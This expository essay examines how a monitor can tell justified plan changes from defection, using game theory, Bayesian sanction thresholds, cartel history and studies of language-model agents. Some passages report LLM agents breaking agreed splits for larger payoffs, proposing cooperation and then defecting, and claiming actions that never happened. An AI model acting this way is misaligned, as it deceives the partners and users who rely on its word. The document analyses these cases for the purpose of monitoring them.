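# Telling justified plan changes from defection when monitoring other agents

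## What a monitor sees when a plan is broken

People, companies and computer programs coordinate by telling one another what they are about to do. A supplier names a delivery date, or one software agent (a program that acts on its own towards a goal) tells another which task it will take on, and others plan around the announcement. When the announced action doesn't happen, whoever was counting on it has to work out whether anyone with the same facts would have agreed to the change, or whether the agent benefited itself at others' expense. The two cases call for very different responses, but they often look identical from outside.

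The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes a case from David Hume in which two neighbours grow corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. Hume's farmers don't trust each other enough to start, and both lose their crops. Suppose instead that they agree to help each other and the first day goes as planned, but the neighbour who has already been helped doesn't turn up on the second. The other farmer can't tell from this absence alone whether his neighbour is ill or has decided not to help because his own corn is already harvested.

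*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of language models bought materials from a shared stock for private projects that earned points. The two agents exchanged messages and then bought separately. If their combined order exceeded the stock, neither scored. In one round, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner agreed and bought its share, but the proposer bought all 10 wood. In another game, an agent proposed taking 6 of the 10 stone and its partner ordered the remaining 4, but the proposer bought all 10. In both rounds, the proposer broke the split it had suggested, and neither agent scored.

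The researchers could look further because each model wrote private notes before acting. In the wood game, the model worked out a purchase from scratch in its notes and never mentioned the agreed split of the wood. In the stone game, the model wrote that ten stone would bring 27 points, "much better than splitting stone". Yao and colleagues classify the first case as forgetting and the second as abandoning an agreement for a bigger payoff. The notes leave some doubt about this classification, because the agent in the wood game was also trying to get 18 points instead of 9, and the agent in the stone game apparently believed that its partner could still get some stone.

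### Terms

An *announced plan* is what an agent has told others it will do, whether or not it promised to. The plan is a *commitment* if the agent owes it to someone, who may rely on it and complain if the agent drops it. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens, 2016) describes promising as communicating the intention of "hereby undertaking an obligation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on promises adds that a promiser owes this obligation only to the people promised, whereas everyone has a claim not to be harmed. Computer scientists write the same relation as a record with four parts. In the version in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent owes a creditor an action once some condition holds. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) instead uses "commitment" for an intention that the agent has settled on, whether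 or not anyone hears of it.

A *deviation* is any action that differs from the announced plan, whatever the reason. It is a *justified plan change* if those relying on the plan would accept it if they knew what the agent knew. It is a *defection* if it serves the agent at their expense and they would not accept it if fully informed. Accidents are neither. The *monitor* is the person, agent or program that compares what an agent does with what it announced. A monitor raises a *false alarm* when it treats a justified or accidental deviation as defection, and commits a *miss* when it treats a defection as justified or accidental. Justified plan changes and defections are both defined by what people would accept if they knew more, and the monitor usually lacks that extra knowledge.

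A monitor sometimes can't tell whether there was a plan to break. Yao and colleagues had a language model search all 2,880 rounds of their main experiment for "agreement abandonment", meaning a public commitment that the final purchase did not match, and it flagged 17.1% of them. In one example, the agent had said it was "leaning toward fiber combinations this round" and then bought no fiber. A partner could take that statement as a plan or as thinking aloud.

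### The prisoner's dilemma

Suspicion has a rational basis, and the standard way to show it is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which is called cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which is called defecting. Any situation with the same ranking of outcomes counts as the same game. With illustrative points, a player receives:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
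|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
| Player defects | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs if the promise is cheap talk, a non-binding message that the sender loses nothing by sending. Hume's farmers play the same game in turns. Once a farmer has received his neighbour's help, he gets 5 if he doesn't return it and 3 if he does.

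Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability p, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − p) in total. Defecting now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when p is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is one half. A milder strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the game famous, but came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament modelled on his.

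Neither strategy depends on why a player defected. "Defect" names a move in the game, so a player who pressed the wrong button has defected as much as one who planned it, and a neighbour with a broken leg gets the same treatment as a shirker. To do better, a monitor has to ask why an agent broke the plan.

### Seven causes of a deviation

| Cause | The neighbour who does not come | Where evidence might lie |
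|---|---|---|
| Error | He mixed up the days | Similar slips on days when they cost him |
| Inability | He has broken his leg | His condition, and what he could do when he promised |
| New information | He has learned that the corn is too wet to cut | Whether that is true, and when he learned it |
| A more urgent duty | His child is ill | Someone else who can confirm it |
| Release by the other party | The farmer's business partner told him to stay at home | The message, and the sender's right to send it |
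| Selfish change of mind | His own corn is in and he wants the day off | Absences that cluster where they pay |
| A plan never meant | He intended from the start to take help and give none | Arrangements he made before promising |

An absence is a defection only if the agent changed its mind for selfish reasons or never meant to follow the plan. A monitor can't distinguish these two cases from the other five after a single absence. A long record helps somewhat, because errors should occur both on days when they hurt the agent and on days when they help it, while selfish deviations should occur when they benefit the agent.

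A record also needs a baseline to compare it with. Wei and colleagues tested whether AI assistants keep promises made in a team chat. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped its promise in 61% of runs after someone with no right to cancel it tried to do so. But it also dropped 64% of promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so it was mostly forgetting rather than obeying the wrong person, which no single run could have revealed. The 64% also included some reasonable questions. One type of request asked for an announcement without giving its text, and several models, including Llama, asked for the text instead of posting, which the scoring counted as a dropped promise.

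Of the causes of a broken plan, inability is the one a monitor can sometimes establish before anything goes wrong. For example, a chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow may be unable to run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) detects such promises by comparing what the agent says with the tools it has at that moment, so the monitor does not need to observe later behaviour. When the agent had no tools and no information about its own set-up, 45.9% of responses from four small open models made an impossible promise or reported an action that had not happened, compared with 4.4% from a frontier model.

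New information and urgent duties can make even the worst-looking deviation correct. As Liberman (2020) notes, philosophers widely accept that weightier considerations can override the obligation a promise creates, so breaking the promise may be permissible all things considered. But a monitor can't see those considerations in the behaviour alone. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) faces the same difficulty in a party game where hidden "werewolves" pose as villagers. The baseline is a running estimate of who the wolves are, and a deviation is a vote against someone other than the top suspect. Such a vote may be a blunder, a sound use of information the estimate left out, or a wolf's attempt to look innocent by voting against a fellow wolf.

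Misunderstanding is a kind of error that is easy to mistake for bad faith. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports games between language models in which option A meant defecting and option B meant cooperating. In one exchange, the model Claude described both players choosing A as cooperation. A monitor that compared Claude's words with its moves would find a mismatch, but Claude may have mixed up the labels. In another exchange, Claude proposed that both players choose B, then defected while its partner cooperated.

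That last sequence is equally consistent with an agent that selfishly changed its mind and one that never meant to follow its plan. Bergstra and Burgess define a deception as announcing one intention while hiding another that is incompatible with it, and they point out that other agents cannot observe the intention behind a promise. The two cases differ only in when the agent formed its private intention. This difference may hardly matter when deciding how to respond to today's loss, but it matters more when judging the next announcement. An agent that changes its mind under temptation still gives useful notice when the temptation is small, while one that never means its plans gives none.

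### How probable defection is, and when to act on it

Since a deviation rarely settles its own cause, the monitor has to work with probabilities. Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that 5% of agents are defectors, that defectors deviate from their announced plans 90% of the time, and that honest agents deviate 10% of the time for innocent reasons. Suppose also that the monitor can ask a deviating agent for an explanation and check it, and that honest agents can support theirs 90% of the time and defectors 30%. Among 10,000 agents:

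| | Honest agents | Defectors | Share who are defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Deviated | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| Deviated, explanation held up | 855 | 135 | 14% |
| Deviated, explanation failed | 95 | 315 | 77% |

A deviation is nine times as probable from a defector as from an honest agent (0.9 against 0.1), so its *likelihood ratio* is 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, and the probability that the agent is a defector is about 0.32. More than two thirds of the agents who deviated are honest, because honest agents are so much more common in the population. The probability would be 0.08 if defectors were 1% of the population and 0.69 if they were 20%.

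The monitor updates on the agent's explanation in the same way. A defector's explanation holds up under checking a third as often as an honest agent's (0.3 against 0.9), so one that holds up lowers the probability of defection to about 0.14. A defector's explanation fails seven times as often (0.7 against 0.1), so one that fails raises the probability to about 0.77. If defectors' explanations passed the check as often as honest agents' do, the ratio would be one and the explanation would not change the probability.

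Whether to impose a *sanction*, any costly response from refusing further deals to retaliation, depends also on what mistakes cost. Call the probability of defection p, the cost of a false alarm C_fa and the cost of a miss C_miss. Sanctioning costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, because it is a mistake only if the agent is honest. Letting the matter go costs p × C_miss. Sanctioning is therefore cheaper when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_fa, which rearranges to

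p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for courts. The threshold for conviction is a 0.9 probability of guilt if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor in the example should sanction only when the probability of defection is above 0.5. It should therefore let a bare deviation pass (0.32) but sanction the agent if its explanation fails (0.77). If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.2, and a bare deviation is enough for a sanction even though the agent is probably honest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about banks, which can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.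 An explanation that holds up brings the probability back below the threshold, so the monitor should not sanction. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8, and even a failed explanation does not quite justify a sanction.

A monitor can calculate the value of asking agents to explain their deviations before sanctioning them. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4. Sanctioning all 1,400 deviating agents produces 950 false alarms, a loss of 950. Sanctioning only those whose explanations fail produces 95 false alarms and 135 misses, a loss of 635. Checking explanations is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than about 0.23 per deviation.

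The rule counts the harm from mistakes but ignores the benefits of correct decisions. A threshold of 0.9 also does not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, since the actual ratio depends on the mix of cases. Another objection is fairness, which legal theorists illustrate with a rodeo where only 499 of 1,000 spectators paid. Each spectator is more likely than not a gatecrasher, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against any of them on that figure alone. A monitor that sanctions at 0.32 is easier to defend, because the agent did deviate, but the rise from 5% to 32% still depends on how other agents behave. Checking the explanation adds evidence about this agent's own case, so it is worth doing even when the calculation is close.

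Estimating these probabilities and losses requires several kinds of evidence. Researchers can use game theory to derive which responses sustain cooperation at a given error rate, but they have to get the rate from elsewhere. Computer-science models define when an agent may drop a commitment, precisely enough for a program to check. Experiments with people measure how they treat partners whose intentions they cannot see, and which reasons they accept. With AI agents, researchers can set the cause of a deviation themselves and sometimes read the agent's private notes, though mostly in artificial tasks. Records from aviation and military exercises cover monitoring with real stakes, but nobody can repeat the events to find out the reason for a deviation.

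## Game theory of punishing on uncertain evidence

A sanction threshold is based on a fixed share of defectors, but that share can change when agents know how the monitor decides. Suppose almost nobody defects, so the monitor excuses every deviation as probably innocent. Agents will notice that defection goes unpunished, and more of them will defect. To prevent this, the monitor has to punish on weak evidence often enough that agents don't gain by defecting, even if nearly everyone it punishes is honest. Game theorists have calculated the losses from this punishment and found some ways to reduce them.

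### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less than they would under competition to keep the price high. Each firm would earn more by secretly selling more than its share. The other firms can't directly observe its sales or the level of demand. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak.

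If firms could always detect cheating, a threat to compete from then on would be enough, and nobody would ever have to carry it out. In Green and Porter's model the evidence is less reliable, and the firms follow a rule with a limited punishment:

1. Each firm starts by producing its agreed share.
2. If the market price falls below an agreed *trigger price*, every firm switches to the higher output it would choose under ordinary competition. This price war lasts for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
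3. When the price war ends, the firms return to their agreed shares until the price next falls below the trigger.

A firm that produces a little extra earns more today but makes a price war slightly more likely. The firms set their shares, the trigger price and the length of the price war so that the extra profit is no greater than the expected loss from the added risk. Each firm then does best to keep to its share.

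The firms know one another's costs, so each can work out that the others have no reason to cheat. In Green and Porter's words, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Whenever the firms start a price war in response to a low price, they all know that demand was weak and that no one cheated.

Green and Porter explain why the firms would still carry out the price war. Once the others have raised their output, a firm gains nothing by holding back on its own. And if the firms didn't punish low prices, nothing would deter them from over-producing in normal times. But after a low price, all the firms would be better off if they agreed to skip the price war just this once. If they expect to reach such an agreement every time, the threat deters nobody. The scheme therefore works only if the firms carry out the price war even when they all believe the low price has an innocent explanation.

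A cartel can spend a lot of its time responding to false alarms. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The normal periods between price wars last 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though no one cheated.

Noisier evidence makes this worse. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) simplify the model to two firms that charge the same price and split the customers. With probability α there are no customers in a given period, and a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether this is why or whether its rival has undercut it. The firms can sustain the high price if

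2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1,

where T is the length of a price war and δ is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now. If δ is 0.95 and α is 0.1, price wars need to last two periods and take up a sixth of the time. If α is 0.3, they need to last three periods, and because they also start more often, they take up nearly half of the time. Once α reaches one half, no price war is long enough to deter undercutting.

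A cartel can reduce this waste by giving up some profit in normal periods in return for fewer or shorter price wars. Green and Porter note that the most profitable agreement does this. A monitor could similarly ask agents for plans that they will have less reason to break.

### What deterrence costs

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived the best payoff that two partners can sustain on imperfect evidence. In each period, each partner cooperates or cheats. Each earns π if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A partner who cheats while the other cooperates earns π + g. The partners can't see each other's actions, but after each period both see the same good or bad signal. A bad signal has probability p if both cooperated and ℓp if one of them cheated, so ℓ is the likelihood ratio of the bad signal. The result covers symmetric equilibria,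 in which both partners always respond to the signals in the same way and so suffer equally from any punishment.

Let L be the future earnings that each partner loses when a bad signal sets off a punishment. Cheating raises the probability of a bad signal from p to ℓp, so it costs the cheater (ℓ − 1)pL on average. This has to be at least as large as the gain g, and the lightest punishment that works is therefore

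L = g / ((ℓ − 1)p).

Honest partners pay this price too. They see a bad signal with probability p in every period, so they lose pL per period on average, which comes to g/(ℓ − 1). Subtracting this from the cooperative payoff gives the best sustainable payoff:

v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

This punishment is the lightest that would deter cheating, and a heavier one would waste more. The partners can't reward good signals instead, because they have nothing better to offer each other than the cooperation they already have.

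Suppose π = 2 and g = 1. If a bad signal is four times as likely after cheating as after cooperation (ℓ = 4), the best payoff is 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67, so false alarms reduce the value of cooperating by a sixth. If ℓ = 1.5, the best payoff is 2 − 2 = 0, which is no better than cheating all the time. A bad signal is still some evidence of cheating in this case, but punishing on it cancels the whole gain from cooperating. Cooperation is better than constant cheating only if ℓ is above 1 + g/π.

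The formula doesn't contain p because two effects cancel. If bad signals are rare, the partners suffer fewer false alarms, but each punishment has to be harsher to deter cheating. A monitor therefore can't avoid the loss just by reserving punishment for rare events. It needs evidence that better distinguishes cheating from bad luck, or agents with less to gain from cheating.

### Reviewing evidence in batches

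Abreu and colleagues found that when partners are patient, reporting signals sooner reduces the scope for cooperation, and so does letting the partners change their actions more often.

To see why, suppose the partners see their signals only every n periods and punish only if all n are bad. Honest partners suffer this with probability pⁿ, and cheating once raises the probability to ℓpⁿ. The lightest punishment that deters cheating now satisfies (ℓ − 1)pⁿL = g, so false alarms cost pⁿL = g/(ℓ − 1), exactly as before. But the partners now pay this once every n periods, because the same threat deters cheating in all of them. Cheating more than once doesn't help, since each further instance multiplies the probability of punishment by ℓ again. For very patient partners, the best payoff rises to about π − g/(n(ℓ − 1)). With π = 2 and g = 1:

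| | Review every period | Every 2 periods | Every 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 4 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.93 |
| ℓ = 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Evidence that was too weak to support any cooperation becomes quite useful when the partners let it accumulate.

However, the punishments must be much larger when reviews are less frequent. If p = 0.1 and ℓ = 4, the required loss L is about 3.3 when the partners review every period, 33 when they review every two periods and 33,000 when they review every five. The partners' harshest punishment is to stop cooperating forever, so a loss of 33,000 is possible only if they expect to work together for about 17,000 more periods.

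The partners also must not learn the signals early. If one of them finds out after two periods that a signal was good, that batch can no longer lead to punishment, so cheating carries no risk until the next batch begins.

The model also leaves out agents who cheat regardless of punishment, a limit that matters more to a monitor that faces some of them. A partner who cheats in all five periods produces five bad signals with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the rule would almost never catch such an agent, even though it is good at discouraging agents who weigh the consequences. A less extreme rule, such as punishing after four bad signals out of five, would catch more of these defectors but also raise more false alarms.

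The formula also assumes that a punishment hurts everyone. Green and Porter assume the same about their cartel, where the firms can't single out a suspect. A monitor usually knows which agent deviated, even if it doesn't know why. It can order that agent to compensate the others, which transfers value within the group, so the group as a whole loses little. An honest agent ordered to compensate the others is still harmed.

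### Feuds between tit-for-tat players

Unlike Green and Porter's firms, two players of tit for tat don't agree in advance when a punishment will end, because each copies the other's last move. Suppose they are cooperating and Ann defects by mistake. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation. They then swap moves every round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player alternates between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

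The feud lasts until somebody makes another mistake, which is as likely to turn it into mutual defection as to end it. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the resulting average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2.25 here. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because feuds then start less often but last longer.

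Noise also hurts tit for tat against a mixed field. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving code of the 63 original entries. Without noise, tit for tat won about 63% of 25,000 repetitions. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, it dropped out of the top ten, and the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came tenth, did better. It mostly copies the opponent, but it has rules for escaping alternating defections, and every 25 moves it reviews the opponent's record and starts defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, since many entrants would have added some protection against errors if the original rules had included noise.

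### Generosity and contrition

One remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. A player using *generous tit for tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q is too large, the other player can exploit this strategy.

Someone who defects once against a generous player gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the defector, who has gone back to cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting once is unprofitable if

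3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

Defecting in every round earns 5q + (1 − q), which is less than the cooperative payoff of 3 as long as q is below one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it is the one that applies. Boerlijst and colleagues give the same figure, saying that a generous player should forgive one third of defections and retaliate against the rest. Between two such players, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

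A generous player ignores the reason for a defection. A player of *contrite tit for tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, considers one possible reason, that the other side started it. Each player starts in good standing, and cooperating keeps or restores it. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the defection was provoked, meaning that the defector was in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite player defects only when provoked.

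Suppose Ann and Ben both use this strategy and Ann defects by mistake. She is now in bad standing, so Ben defects in the next round and keeps his good standing. Ann cooperates in that round and recovers hers. She doesn't retaliate, because Ben's defection was justified, and both cooperate from then on. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that when players make mistakes, a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning no rare alternative can spread once everyone uses it. Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolving populations that began with players who always defected. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, contrite tit for tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs.

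*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the two remedies. Generosity worked well against players who had not adapted to noise, while contrition worked better against players who had. The noise consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, which both players could see.

Contrition fails when the players interpret the same move differently. Suppose Ann cooperates but Ben thinks she defected. Ben defects in the next round, believing she provoked him. Ann knows she did nothing wrong, so she puts Ben in bad standing and defects in the round after. Ben has meanwhile gone back to cooperating and regards her defection as unprovoked. They end up alternating defections, as in ordinary tit for tat, and each believes their own defections were all justified. Boerlijst and colleagues show that a single misreading can start this cycle.

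Occasional misreadings do little harm to generous players, because they forgive without needing to agree on who was at fault. Frequent misreadings are a problem because they reduce the influence of a partner's behaviour on what generous players do. If a generous player misreads each move with probability e, defecting against it lowers the chance that it cooperates in the next round by only (1 − 2e)(1 − q). Repeating the calculation above, with a small correction for rounds in which the generous player retaliates by mistake, gives a highest safe value of q of 1 − 2/(3 − 5e). This is 0.2 if the player misreads one move in ten. If it misreads one in five, the value is zero, so it cannot safely forgive at all.

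Boerlijst and colleagues also discuss a strategy called Pavlov, whose players cooperate only if both sides made the same move in the previous round. The strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | After a mistaken defection | After a misreading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Feud | Feud | Any noise |
| Generous tit for tat | Cooperation resumes after two retaliations on average | The same, if misreadings are rare | Frequent misreadings, constant defectors |
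| Contrite tit for tat | Cooperation resumes after one retaliation | Feud | A single misreading |
| Pavlov | Cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection | The same | Constant defectors |

Against someone who always defects, a generous player earns 0.67 per round and the defector earns 2.33, while a tit-for-tat player soon reduces both payoffs to 1. Forgiveness is therefore a bad idea where defectors are common. In the noisy rerun by Knight and colleagues, the winning strategy cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. A monitor should prefer contrition if all sides can check a shared log of who did what, because contrition then ends disputes quickly without rewarding defectors. Some generosity is safer if each side has only its own view.

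### The railway cartel

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. A cartel of railways called the Joint Executive Committee set rates for carrying grain and other freight east from Chicago. In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter analysed the cartel's weekly figures from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the prices, in favour of the hypothesis that the railways switched between collusion and competition. His estimates were close to the figures in Green and Porter's example, with roughly one ten-week price war a year.

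But prices would also switch back and forth if the railways repeatedly cheated, broke up the cartel and rebuilt it. Green and Porter's model predicts more specifically that price wars follow unexpected falls in demand, without anyone having cheated. Ellison (1994) tested the model against a theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which cartels have most trouble during booms, when cheating is most profitable. He found "some support" for Green and Porter and, according to his later slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), little for the rival theory.

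The same slides contain two results that fit Green and Porter's model less well. Ellison could not identify any strong triggers for the price wars, and he found evidence of some secret price cuts. He suggests that the cartel may not have been designed well enough, and that he may have misdated the price wars or missed a stronger trigger. If some railways did cut prices secretly, not all of the cartel's punishments were false alarms, and its members could not have known which punishments were justified.

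Other explanations of the cartel's breakdowns don't need a trigger price. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes them to the railways' large debts, since a firm that needs cash now has less reason to protect future profits. A cartel of express companies that were all creditors had no breakdowns in the same years, but this compares only two cartels, which may have differed in other ways.

Competition from shipping may also explain some of the cartel's rate cuts. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways for grain, but only when the lakes were free of ice. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) found that the approaching opening of the lakes, unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms all helped to explain when the cartel lowered its rates. It also showed that even a cartel working as well as possible might have had to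 lower its official rate before the ships returned. Some of what looks like punishment in the price records may therefore have been a justified change of plan by the whole cartel.

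## Game theory of announcements and excuses

The firms in Green and Porter's model respond to a price and tit-for-tat players respond to a move, and all of them ignore what the others say. In practice, agents announce their plans and explain why they dropped them. A dishonest agent can say whatever an honest one would, just as easily. Game theorists have worked out when such statements are still informative, and how a monitor can deal with an excuse that only the agent can check.

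### When cheap talk carries information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company deciding whether to offer Sally a demanding job or an easy one. It wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people are miserable in it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the company can take her word. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of one and the company learns nothing. Sally faces no penalty for lying itself in either case, but only in the first would a false belief about her ability hurt her as well as the company.

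In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the cases in between, where the speaker wants to mislead the listener a little. They showed that the speaker then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

For example, suppose a supplier needs anything from 0 to 10 days to deliver, with every time equally likely. The supplier would like the customer to expect the goods one day sooner than they will really arrive, but no sooner than that, because a badly misled customer plans badly and complains. The supplier can credibly send two messages:

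- "Soon" means up to 7 days, and the customer plans for the average, 3.5 days.
- "Late" means 7 to 10 days, and the customer plans for 8.5 days.

A customer plans for 3.5 days after hearing "soon" and 8.5 days after hearing "late". A supplier who needs exactly 7 days would like the customer to expect 6, which is equally far from both plans, so this supplier doesn't mind which message to send. Faster suppliers prefer "soon" and slower ones prefer "late", so nobody gains by lying. Exact dates wouldn't work, because each supplier would understate the time it needs by a day, customers would add the day back, and suppliers would then understate by more. If suppliers wanted to mislead customers by 2.5 days or more, even the two vague messages would stop working.

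A monitor therefore shouldn't hold vagueness against an agent, since a vague plan may be as precise as the agent can credibly be. But a vague plan is also hard to break. If a supplier promises delivery "soon", a customer who planned for 3.5 days and waited for 6 can't say that the supplier deviated from the plan.

The theory also allows listeners to ignore everything speakers say, which leaves speakers no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd among people who share a language. They think listeners start from a statement's literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

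### Two tests for a stated plan

Unlike Sally, whose ability is already fixed when she describes it, an agent that announces a plan still has to decide whether to carry it out. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to the announcement. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to follow the plan once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to have dinner together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests.

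Farrell and Rabin also discuss two games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In their prisoner's dilemma, two colleagues choose between high and low effort on a joint project. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and rabbits, which each can catch alone. Counting high effort and stag hunting as cooperation, the speaker receives:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
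|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 9 |
| Only the speaker cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 8 | 8 |
| Neither cooperates | 6 | 7 |

Suppose the speaker says "I will cooperate" and the partner believes it and cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speaker gets 7 for keeping the plan and 8 for breaking it, so the announcement is not self-committing. It is self-committing in the stag hunt, where the speaker gets 9 for keeping the plan and 8 for breaking it.

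The message isn't self-signaling in either game. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if her partner hunts the stag and 7 if he competes for the rabbits, so she too wants him to believe that she will hunt the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that her message is worthless even though the game gives her a reason to keep her word. Her partner should hunt the stag only if the probability p that she will is at least 7/8, since 9p has to be at least 8p + 7(1 − p). If hunters with either plan send the same message, hearing it can't make him any surer that she will hunt the stag.

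Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. Farrell had earlier replied that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses her action before sending her message, but that if she speaks first and expects her partner to believe her, she then has a good reason to hunt the stag. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested both orders with students. In a stag hunt, those who announced cooperation cooperated 94% of the time if they spoke first, but 57% of the time if they had already chosen. In a prisoner's dilemma, only 10% followed through.

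A monitor can apply the two tests before anyone acts, because they depend only on the payoffs. If an agent breaks a self-committing plan that its partner believed, selfishness is a poor explanation, because breaking the plan left the agent worse off. The monitor should first consider a mistake, new information, or the agent's doubts about whether its partner would cooperate, and should check that it has the payoffs right. A broken promise in a prisoner's dilemma played once is much less surprising, and nobody should have relied on that promise.

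Repeating the game helps an announcement pass only one of the tests. Farrell and Rabin imagine one firm telling its rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", and proposing that both return to competition if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal, because it gains for one period if its rival agrees.

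A deposit can make an announcement pass both tests, although the announcement is then no longer cheap talk. Hume's farmer has to decide whether to help a neighbour who promises to help in return. With the payoffs used earlier, the neighbour gets 3 if he keeps the promise, 5 if he breaks it and 1 if the farmer doesn't trust him. If he hands over a deposit that he loses by breaking the promise, he does better to keep it whenever the deposit is above 2. If the deposit is above 4, a neighbour who already plans to break the promise has no reason to make it, because he would end up with less than the 1 he gets without the farmer's trust.

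### Excuses nobody can check

An agent usually has more to gain from a false excuse than from a false plan, because by the time it makes the excuse it has already benefited from breaking the plan. Canzoneri (1984) studied such a case in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*. A central bank lets the money supply grow faster than its target. The bank says it did this to keep prices stable, because it expected people to want to hold more money. Its critics reply that it was creating inflation to raise employment. Canzoneri points out that outsiders can't settle the argument, because the bank's forecast is private.

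Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, use a slightly different version of the model to show why the bank would lie. Inflation equals growth in the money supply minus growth in the demand for money. Output rises above its normal level only if inflation is higher than people expected when they set their wages. The bank wants inflation on target but would also like higher output.

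Suppose the bank has a 2% inflation target, wants output 2% above normal, and gives both goals equal weight. If the bank forecasts that money demand will grow by 3%, it should let the money supply grow by 5%. But if people trust it, it does best to create one extra point of inflation, so it expands the money supply by 6% and says that its forecast was 4%. People later find out how much money demand grew, but this doesn't expose the lie, because honest forecasts are often wrong too.

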